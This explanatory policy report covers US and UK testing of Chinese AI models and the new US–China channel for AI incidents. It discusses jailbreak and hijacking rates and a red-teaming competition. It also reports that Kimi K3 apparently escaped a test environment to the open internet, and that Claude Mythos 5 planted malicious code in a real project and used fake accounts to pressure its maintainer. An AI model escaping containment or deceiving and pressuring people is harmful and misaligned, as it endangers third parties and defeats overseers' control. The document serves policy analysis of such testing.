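CAISI and UK AISI ran the Kimi K3 tests jointly, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two of them. The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards taking over the machine. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent but never gained full control, whereas the most capable models gained it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The second was the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that Mythos was the first model to complete. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts,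 while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. The simulated network had no defenders, so Kimi K3's one success shows a danger to small, badly protected companies more than to well-guarded ones.

### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the *Journal* relied on unnamed sources. These sources said the pause would last while the government carried out the 2 June executive order, and that CAISI would keep testing models internally.

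The order gave much of the work on cyber capabilities to other agencies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA are to develop the classified tests, and the NSA's director decides when to share results with developers and researchers (Budd 2026). Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued, among other things, that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

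If CAISI did pause publication, it still published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, nine days after completing it (CAISI, 2026), and results for Kimi K3, also Chinese, on 23 July. NIST also lists a later item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, but no report since June devoted to an American model. Either the pause lasted about five weeks, or officials never meant it to cover Chinese models. If only reports on American models stopped, foreign governments now see a US testing body that publishes the weaknesses of Chinese models alone.

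CAISI seems to have stopped publishing results on state narratives. Its reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain none, although the Action Plan called for them. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick whether CAISI would test for propaganda again. Khanna also complained about turnover in CAISI's leadership. One head lost the post after four days in April, and the next resigned in July after three months. The turnover is a problem for foreign institutes too, because technical exchanges usually depend on people who know each other and stay in their jobs.

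The reported pause came out of an argument within the US government over who should test American models, so none of this looks like an effect of refusing foreign ones.

### Whether the tests are fair

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford calls the 2025 evaluation a "political hit piece" that mixes security research with industrial policy. Hartford develops models with the refusals removed, so is unlikely to see weak refusals as much of a fault. But the complaint about industrial policy is fair. Lutnick announced the results with the words "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses a new name for CAISI, lists ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards among the centre's tasks. A foreign government could reasonably doubt that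 the centre would publish a result that embarrassed an American company.

CAISI's later reports are the best evidence that it isn't purely a marketing office. In them, it announced that a DeepSeek model was cheaper than its American rival and that GLM-5.2 had resisted every public hijacking attack. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI also chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't keep only the unflattering ones. The British institute put its name to the Kimi K3 findings as well. All this makes the results on Chinese models more believable, but it doesn't show how CAISI would handle bad results for an American one.

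Another objection is that CAISI tested the models under different conditions. Closed American models often run behind classifiers, while someone who downloads a Chinese model gets only the refusals trained into it. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the American models' safeguards with the extra protection on and the Chinese models without any. The gap in results therefore partly reflects the difference between a hosted service and a downloaded model.

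CAISI says it tested the downloaded weights without added filters because people who host the models themselves would use them that way. That is a reasonable choice, but a ministry running GLM-5.2 could add its own screening model, and several are free. CAISI also didn't examine any filters DeepSeek runs on its servers for users of its app. To find out which developer trained its model more carefully, CAISI would have to compare all the models without filters.

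The 2025 evaluation allows a rough version of that comparison because it included gpt-oss. Hartford overlooks this when complaining that NIST compared DeepSeek with no other open models, and calls gpt-oss very easy to jailbreak elsewhere in the same essay. If gpt-oss was one of four American models behind the 8 percent average, it complied with at most 32 percent of the malicious requests, even if the other three refused them all. This is far below R1-0528's 94 percent, so the lack of extra filters probably can't explain most of the difference.

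Hartford also objects to the private benchmarks, which outsiders can't check. CAISI keeps them private because developers may train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, and then score better than they should. On GPQA, a public science test, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. On PortBench, a private software test, they scored 44 and 60. Training on public questions could have produced this pattern, but so could a real weakness in software. CAISI could settle this by showing the private questions to a second institute that promises not to pass them on.

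The objection about narratives is harder to answer. Hartford points out that CAISI looked only for Chinese bias. CAISI also asked the American models the same questions, but every question concerned China, so the test could not have revealed an American slant on, say, the Iraq war.

### Whether the bans relied on the tests

The main bans outside the United States came too early to rely on CAISI's evaluation. Mullin's order came later, but none of its three known sources is a CAISI report. The order mostly addresses software flaws and threats to data, whereas CAISI tested how the downloaded model behaves.

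The choice of models also suggests that test results did not decide which ones to remove. CAISI found that the safeguards of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 allow help with exploit development, but the federal order names only DeepSeek. If the order had been based on test results, officials would have had to remove those two as well, or at least explain why they could stay.

Test results also apply to particular models, while the order removes everything a company makes. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found that, when jailbroken, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale broke the rules in about 45 percent of cases and the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2 in about 10 percent. An agency that relied on such results might ban only the Speciale model.

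CAISI's tests may influence purchases more in future. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the US government's central purchasing agency, to support model evaluation during procurement.

### Chinese tests and the American models they can reach

Compulsory testing in China is mostly about content. A public chatbot has to refuse nearly all of a set of forbidden questions before it can be registered. A model that gives the answers Chinese regulators want on Taiwan or Tiananmen will score badly on CAISI's narrative test. The two governments are unlikely ever to agree on how a model should answer such questions, but they have much less reason to disagree about whether it should help somebody make a nerve agent.

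Chinese institutions also study that kind of danger. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* in July 2025. The paper covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. For each area, the laboratory sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line beyond which a developer should suspend the model's development or release. None of the models tested crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

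Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, began publishing a risk monitor in late 2025. It runs benchmarks on models from Chinese, American and European companies, covering cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia scores each model's capability and safety, then combines the two scores into a risk index. A capable model with good refusals can therefore rank as less risky than a weaker model that answers everything. CAISI reports capability and safety separately, so a model could look alarming in CAISI's cyber results and moderate on Concordia's index even if neither tester made a mistake.

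China's national AI Safety Governance Framework, which a government standards committee revised in September 2025, also lists loss of control and the spread of knowledge about weapons as risks. It is guidance and carries no penalties. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, launched an initiative to pool evaluations. Pooling could save laboratories from repeating expensive tests, but the results can be combined only if the laboratories run the tests the same way.

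How well Chinese testers can examine an American model depends on how its developer releases it. They can download open-weight models such as gpt-oss, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and test them in all the ways CAISI tests DeepSeek. OpenAI and Anthropic block access to their closed models from mainland China. Chinese researchers still publish scores for some of these, presumably by using foreign accounts or resellers. They can test only the version with safeguards, and the developer may close the account during a test. They cannot access models released to selected partners, such as Mythos 5. Even Fable 5, a public model, was unavailable to everyone for 19 days in June 2026.

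American testers have much better access to models than Chinese testers do. They can download many of China's strongest models, and American developers let CAISI switch off some safeguards to see what their models can do without them. CAISI could therefore compare GLM-5.2 with an early version of Mythos, which no Chinese institute could have done. If Beijing limits the export of advanced models, as it proposed in October 2026, American testers may lose much of this advantage.

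### The network of government institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them, and in February 2025 it formed its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, by linking existing institutions such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The network left China out two months before DeepSeek released R1, so the later bans on DeepSeek can't explain the omission.

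In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The new name fits the members' work fairly well, because they have spent much of their time finding out why their measurements differ.

The institutes have run three joint exercises. In the first, a pilot in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, answering from a given text without making things up, and handling several languages. The pilot was meant mainly to show the institutes what goes wrong when they try to run the same test.

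*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes the second exercise, much of which Singapore and Japan organised. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and put them to two open-weight models in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. A second AI model judged the answers, and people who spoke the language checked its judgements. Both the strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI judge varied with the language and the type of harm. A tester who works only in English and relies on an AI judge can therefore miss serious weaknesses in other languages.

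The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The participants were more interested in how to run such tests than in ranking the models. Their report names nine participating members, and the United States is not among them. American officials have kept working with Britain outside these exercises, most visibly on Kimi K3. The network has published a list of key practices and open questions in measurement.

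The design of the second exercise would suit a test that included China, because all the institutes could run the same open-weight models and none had to reveal anything about a secret one. Singapore could probably host it, since it has good relations with both governments. China has not been invited, and the members would first have to decide whether they want to invite it.

### How honest testers get different numbers

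Suppose a model complies with a malicious request 20 percent of the time. One institute sends each of 100 such requests once, gets about 20 harmful answers, and reports a failure rate of about 20 percent. Another sends each request ten times and counts it as a failure if the model complies even once. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − 0.2)^10, or about 0.89, so the second institute reports about 89 percent for the same model and the same requests. Both figures are useful, because the first describes the risk from a casual user who gives up after one refusal and the second describes the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

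Nobody can reliably convert a success rate for one attempt per request into a rate for ten attempts, because the formula assumes that every request has the same chance of success. If each of 100 requests has a 20 percent chance, about 89 percent will succeed at least once in ten attempts. If the model always complies with 20 of the requests and never with the other 80, the rate stays at 20 percent however many attempts are made. Real models fall somewhere in between, so the second institute, making ten attempts, could find anything from 20 to 89 percent. To reconcile their results, the two institutes have to exchange scores for each request as well as the averages.

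The headline ratios between models also shrink when an attacker can try repeatedly. In CAISI's hijacking test, R1 tried to steal login codes in 37 percent of cases and the American models in 4 percent, a ratio of about nine. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts, the rates would be about 99 and 34 percent, and the ratio would fall to about three. R1 would still be clearly worse, but the American models wouldn't be safe either. Leading models also failed under repeated attempts in a public competition that CAISI analysed with the British institute and the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeded at least once against each, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

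The number of attempts is only one of the choices that can change a result. CAISI's own reports contain several others:

| Choice | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Z.ai's recommended instructions for maths questions | Scores 5 to 10 percent lower without them |
| Choice of attack | Public attacks or a search for tailored ones | GLM-5.2 resists all of the first kind but not the second |
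| Meaning of success | Finishing a simulated attack or the average step reached | Kimi K3 succeeds once in ten attempts, or gets about halfway |
| Choice of benchmarks | DeepSeek's selection or CAISI's | V4 Pro is about two months behind, or about eight |

CAISI gives each model a single score, based on which questions it solves and how hard those questions are for other models. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. CAISI converts the gap to months by looking up when an American model first reached V4 Pro's level. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only cyber tasks and puts V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind.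 Three sources could give a minister gaps of two, six and eight months without any of them lying, because they measured different things.

Results can differ even when the tester and the benchmark are the same. CAISI's report of 8 July gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, and its joint report with the British two weeks later gives 24 percent. The small difference may be due to chance or slightly different settings. But a law that barred models scoring above 22 percent would allow GLM-5.2 based on the first score and bar it based on the second.

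Small samples add to the problem. Kimi K3 finished the simulated network attack once in ten attempts. That result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. If the true rate is 10 percent, an institute that could run only five attempts would see no successes 59 percent of the time, and it might tell its government that the model can't complete the attack.

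Institutes can prevent most of these misunderstandings without diplomacy by stating their settings and reproducing a known result before they report a new one. When CAISI runs a Chinese model on its own computers, it first checks that it gets the developer's published score on a public benchmark, which shows that it has set the model up properly. In its guidance on benchmark statistics, NIST also asks testers to write down the assumptions behind their analysis.

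### What rivals could share

Several proposals start from what the United States and China already agree on. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries and finds considerable overlap in worries about unreliable systems and a lack of transparency. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which researchers from both countries helped to write, argues that competitors can share work that makes everyone safer and gives nobody much of an advantage, as rival aircraft makers share information about accidents.

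Overlapping worries make a conversation possible, but they don't show which technical details are safe to hand over. The four hazards that Bucknall and colleagues examine are more useful for that. Applied to the kinds of tests described here, they suggest roughly this division:

| Subject | What the rival would learn | Suitable for sharing? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics and reporting formats | Almost nothing about any model | Yes |
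| Ways to contain a model during a test | Some details of the test computers | Yes, without those details |
| Refusal rates of open-weight models | Little it could not measure itself | Yes |
| Private test questions | Enough to train a model to pass | Only under close control |
| Attacks that beat a strong model | A tool that probably works on weaker models too | Rarely |
| Methods for drawing out weapons or hacking skills | How to get more out of its own models | No |
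| Detailed results for an unreleased model | What the other side can do | No |

Both sides gain from sharing findings about containment, for example. Khanna's letter cites researchers who said that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment in August 2026 and reached the open internet. A Chinese laboratory that tests an American model could face the same problem. A description of the flaw that let Kimi K3 out would help the laboratory fix its own test environment, and would reveal little about how powerful the model is.

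Attacks are riskier to share because an attack on one model may also work on others. In the hijacking competition, attacks that worked on the most robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but attacks on weak models rarely worked on robust ones. If CAISI gave a Chinese institute an attack that works on the best American model, that attack would probably work on many other models, including those of American companies with poorer defences. An attack that works only on a weak, older model would be much safer to share, but less useful to the recipient.

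Two governments could compare results from biology tests more easily if the tests don't grade accuracy. Testing whether a model's advice on making a pathogen is correct requires an answer key that no government would share. CAISI's test of biological safeguards records only whether the model answers and in how much detail. But even the list of questions may reveal which dangers worry a government most.

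A first joint test could use one American and one Chinese open-weight model, for example gpt-oss and a version of Qwen. Choosing Qwen would avoid the exception that CAISI may need to run a DeepSeek model. Each side would run both models with the same harmless or mildly sensitive requests, the same settings and the same number of attempts, and then compare the scores request by request. If the scores differed, the two sides could trace the difference to a translation, a chip or a judge. Neither government would learn anything about the other's most dangerous models, but they would learn whether they can get the same scores from the same test.

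Export law is another reason to publish findings. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is on the Commerce Department's blacklist, so sending it unpublished findings could raise the same legal question that kept Huawei out of FIRST. A public report is therefore the simplest legal way for Z.ai to learn that its model never refuses to build exploits, and a lasting ban on CAISI's reports would remove that option.

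The two governments will probably not share their most valuable results, those for their strongest unreleased models. They could still agree on a test procedure, run it on their own models and tell each other only whether a model had crossed an agreed threshold. A "yes" would still reveal that the capability exists, and the rival would have no way to check a "no". They plan to exchange testing practices as part of their incident channel, which requires less disclosure because each side can explain how it tests without sharing its results.

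## The United States–China channel for AI incidents

The September 2026 agreement to set up an incident channel is the most concrete result so far of talks between the United States and China about AI risk. By early December, neither government had announced that the channel was open.

### From Geneva to Manhattan

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May, according to Fudan University. In Lima in November 2024, the two presidents said that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. No second round of the Geneva talks followed. DeepSeek released R1 on the day Biden left office, so the talks had stalled before any government refused the model.

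Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said they had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two leaders signed nothing on guardrails (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials were planning a first session for September.

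On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented this as a way to communicate rather than anything like a treaty. Citing Nikkei, Stanciuc adds that the Americans also intended to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and to ask laboratories in both countries to share threat information.

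Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. This kept a long-running dispute from blocking the proposal, but it also meant Washington wasn't offering what Beijing most wanted in return. China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, called the talks "not bad", but Beijing did not publicly respond to the proposal that weekend.

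On 24 September Trump seemed to rule out an agreement, saying he expected no moves towards guardrails at his summit with Xi and wanted to leave the matter "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the same summit. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, had already noticed that Trump's public statements differed from what officials were discussing. The two governments announced the channel on 26 September. An alert system was probably acceptable to both presidents because it doesn't limit what either country's developers may build.

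### What each government announced

The two governments issued separate statements. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which The Korea Times quotes at length in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). ABC News describes the Chinese foreign ministry's statement as a single page with few details.

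| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | Artificial intelligence |
| Warnings | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication mechanism for AI-related incidents |
| Dialogue | An "SI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November | A dialogue on AI in November |
| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |

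The U.S. and Chinese accounts agree on substance, so neither government appears to have announced something the other had rejected. They differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects" Trump's change of term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

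Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, and few if any incidents today would involve such a system. Trump uses the term for AI in general, because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The officials who negotiated the text presumably understand this, but a duty officer deciding years from now whether a misbehaving coding assistant is an "SI incident" may not, so a definition would help.

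CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the emphasis on working-level contact mattered more because it could make the relationship depend less on the two presidents. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

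### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech in New York. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. In the same speech, he said the United States wanted to "de-risk, not to decouple", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). On that view, the United States can remove DeepSeek from government offices and still discuss testing with China.

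The presidents met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Trump told NBC afterwards that both sides thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports the interview and also quotes Trump as saying the same day that he would not allow strong regulation meant to control the technology. The phrase "minimum guardrails" may signal a change of mood since September, but without a definition nobody could yet say whether a developer had broken one.

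In the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump named super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for more cooperation, while Xi still used the term "AI". The account mentions neither minimum guardrails nor the incident channel.

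The next day, Bessent claimed a larger result, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent also described it more narrowly, as a rule about "major" military operations, and the Chinese account contains only Xi's general appeal for human control. Until the governments publish an agreed text, it is safer to treat this as an understanding between the leaders than as a new norm.

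The promised November dialogue took place if the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen counts. The Korea Times took the "next exchange" to mean that meeting, and Bessent had said Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. No separate session of AI officials or experts that month is publicly known. The governments also didn't announce a definition of an incident, an exchange of testing methods or an opening date for the channel. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

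### Talks and restrictions in the same months

Both governments kept restricting technology while they talked:

| 2026 | Talks | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| May | The presidents agree to a dialogue | Beijing keeps out Nvidia H200 chips that Washington has licensed |
| June–July | Officials plan a September session | Washington cuts off foreign access to two Anthropic models for almost three weeks, and issues the DeepSeek order without publishing it; Beijing plans to admit some H200s |
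| 20–26 September | Bessent proposes alerts; the governments announce a channel | Chip controls stay in place and off the agenda |
| October | No known session | Beijing proposes limits on exporting advanced models; Washington publishes the DeepSeek order and sanctions five Chinese entities |
| 10 November | Bessent describes the channel and an exchange of testing practices | Most licensed H200s still can't enter mainland China |
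| 16–19 November | The presidents meet in Shenzhen | Three days earlier, Washington limits China's access to chips in overseas data centres |

A government can evidently refuse another's AI products and still agree to discuss AI accidents with it. The month before the Shenzhen meeting is better evidence of this than the September agreement, because Beijing may not have known about the DeepSeek order in September. By November it had formally objected to the order and had just seen Washington tighten the chip rules, but Xi still listed AI risk as a subject for cooperation.

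Much of the right-hand column lists cases of withholding technology, including the limits on Anthropic's models, China's export proposal and the November chip rules. The main refusals are the DeepSeek order, which was mild, and Beijing's block on the H200, which it had slightly relaxed before the talks began. The sequence therefore shows that the talks survived a general technology dispute, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of refusal.

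Both governments have also had to give up very little for the talks so far. Agreeing to set up a channel reveals no secrets and commits nobody to a budget, so such an agreement could survive hostility that would stop a joint test. The trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027, gave them another reason to get along. The channel might already have staff if neither side had restricted anything, but nobody can tell from one sequence of events.

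The promised exchange of testing practices would be a harder test of whether refusal blocks cooperation. If the two sides chose a DeepSeek model for the exchange and CAISI couldn't get permission to run that model, refusal would have blocked a specific piece of cooperation.

### What a working channel needs

A telephone line between Washington and Beijing is easy to install. For it to be useful in an emergency, the two governments must also agree on how serious an incident has to be to warrant a call, name an office on each side to handle calls, protect the information they exchange, and commit to answering.

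The threshold determines which incidents require a warning. If it is too low, officials will get too many reports of chatbots behaving oddly, and if it is too high, the first warning will arrive after the damage. The rule could follow a 1986 nuclear safety convention that binds both countries. It requires a state to give notice of an accident whose radioactive release could matter for the safety of another state. An equivalent rule for AI could cover any incident in which a model has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm in the other country. Bessent's proposal instead covers national security events, and apparently leaves each government to decide which incidents qualify. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not say what would count.

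The channel needs an office in each government that is staffed day and night and has authority to send a message without waiting for a minister. The American and Soviet governments opened such offices in 1988, called Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, to exchange messages in agreed formats. Choosing the office is harder for AI, because the officials who understand a model's behaviour seldom handle diplomatic emergencies.

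Warnings about a model need protection because they also reveal something about what the model can do. The sender could reduce this risk by describing what the other side needs to look for without explaining how the model caused the incident. The receiver could promise not to publish the warning or use it to justify sanctions. Without such a promise, a Chinese official who reports an accident with a Chinese model might reasonably expect the United States to cite the report in its next sanctions order.

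A duty to answer makes a response more likely in a crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. The two countries had a line, but neither was obliged to answer it. A modest rule could require the receiver to confirm receipt of a message within an hour and to say within a day whether its country is affected.

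How the channel would work is not publicly settled. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported two days before the Shenzhen meeting that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, so the side whose model was involved would normally give the first warning.

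### Divided agencies

The usual explanation for such slow progress is mistrust. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) describes two governments that each see the other as the problem. Another argument is that divisions within each government limit the talks as much as mistrust does, because the officials at the talks can't speak for those who would have to act.

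For the Geneva meeting, Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that four Chinese agencies responsible for science, planning, the internet and industry took part only in support. It also says that Beijing seemed to treat the dialogue partly as a way to steady the relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted to manage specific risks. Diplomats would have struggled to answer detailed questions about model testing even if they had trusted the Americans completely.

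In 2026 the delegations were better matched, but the negotiators on both sides were mainly economic and trade officials. On the American side, the Treasury speaks for the channel, the Commerce Department is responsible for CAISI and the chip controls, and the National Security Agency is helping to develop classified cyber tests. Bessent had voiced differences with Commerce over chip restrictions but played them down after Shenzhen. A Chinese developer would report a cyberattack first to the internet regulator or the police, and neither is known to have a role in the new channel.

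This argument explains the lack of responsible offices and the slow follow-up better than it explains secrecy. Even a single, well-organised American office would hesitate to tell Beijing what the best American model had done. That mistrust may last for decades, but governments can fix the division of labour fairly quickly, for example by sending CAISI and its closest Chinese counterpart to the next session.

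### Who has to report an incident at home

A government can't pass on a warning that it never receives. Developers usually learn of a problem first, so the channel depends partly on domestic reporting rules, and these differ a great deal:

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Theft of a model's weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its own developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police |
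| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Broadly the same | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
| The EU's AI Act, with its code of practice for the most capable models | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
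| China's cybersecurity incident rules, in force since November 2025 | A cyber incident rated "relatively major" or worse, for example one that costs over 5 million yuan | 4 hours for most network operators, 1 hour for critical infrastructure | The provincial internet regulator; for critical infrastructure, the sector's regulator and the police |

California counts harm as catastrophic when a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The EU's threshold is much lower, since one death can be enough. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

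Unlike the others, China's rules don't mention AI as such. They apply to any operator whose network suffers an incident, whatever the cause. A hospital in Shanghai would have to report ransomware within hours, but a laboratory whose model had escaped a test environment without damaging anything might have nothing to report. The rules require fast reporting but are likely to leave out near misses. California's rules cover at least one kind of near miss, deception by a model, but they allow 15 days to report it, while most Chinese operators get four hours.

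None of these laws requires anyone to inform a foreign government, but some allow it. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass a report to the federal government, which could then use the channel, but the law doesn't require it to. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement, but no such arrangement with China is known.

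China is stricter about what private parties may send abroad. Its 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities forbid anyone from giving details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation, except the product's supplier. A Chinese laboratory whose model finds a dangerous flaw in American software may therefore warn the company that makes it, but not CAISI. American export controls create a similar problem when the recipient is a blacklisted company. They led FIRST, the network of incident response teams, to suspend Huawei. A channel between governments could help with both problems, because officials can authorise disclosures that companies would be afraid to make.

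### Common formats for reports

Even a permitted report helps little if the recipient can't match it with its own records. In February 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, which lists 29 pieces of information about an incident and makes seven of them mandatory. The full list suits researchers looking for patterns across many incidents, but an emergency message needs something closer to the seven mandatory items.

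The OECD separates incidents, in which an AI system has caused harm, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. The American and Chinese governments could use their channel to send urgent warnings when harm has begun and slower notices about hazards that the other country may also face.

Under the G7's Hiroshima Process reporting framework, which the OECD launched the same month, companies voluntarily describe how they manage AI risks, including how they handle incidents. Readers can compare the companies' procedures, but companies can't use the framework to issue an urgent warning.

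China belongs to neither organisation, but it could still use the OECD's format, which is public. A bilateral channel needs only a form that officials on both sides can read, though the two governments would have to agree on translations of a few terms, starting with "incident".

### The Mythos 5 test

A July 2026 case shows how these rules would work together. Britain's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and the model's cyber safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make an attack less likely, so the model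 had not simply mistaken a stranger's project for part of the test.

The incident probably would not have required a report under any of the four laws. Nobody was hurt and no system is known to have been damaged. California's clause on deception covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around its controls, but Mythos deceived an outsider. New York's law was not yet in force. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, though Anthropic could have informed the AI Office voluntarily. No operator in China had suffered anything to report. Britain has no general law requiring developers to report AI incidents, but a government body had run the test and already knew.

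Suppose instead that the maintainer had accepted the code, and that companies in the United States, Europe and China had installed it and lost data:

| Rule | Who would have to tell whom |
|---|---|
| California | Anthropic would tell the Office of Emergency Services only if the damage reached the catastrophic level or loss of control had led to injury or death |
| New York | The same test would apply from 2027, with a report due to the new state office within 72 hours |
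| European Union | Anthropic would probably tell the AI Office, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| China | Operators with large enough losses would tell their regulators within hours |

Chinese regulators might hear of the damage first, but they would know only that somebody had planted malicious code in a popular program. The people who knew a model had planted it during a test would be in London and San Francisco.

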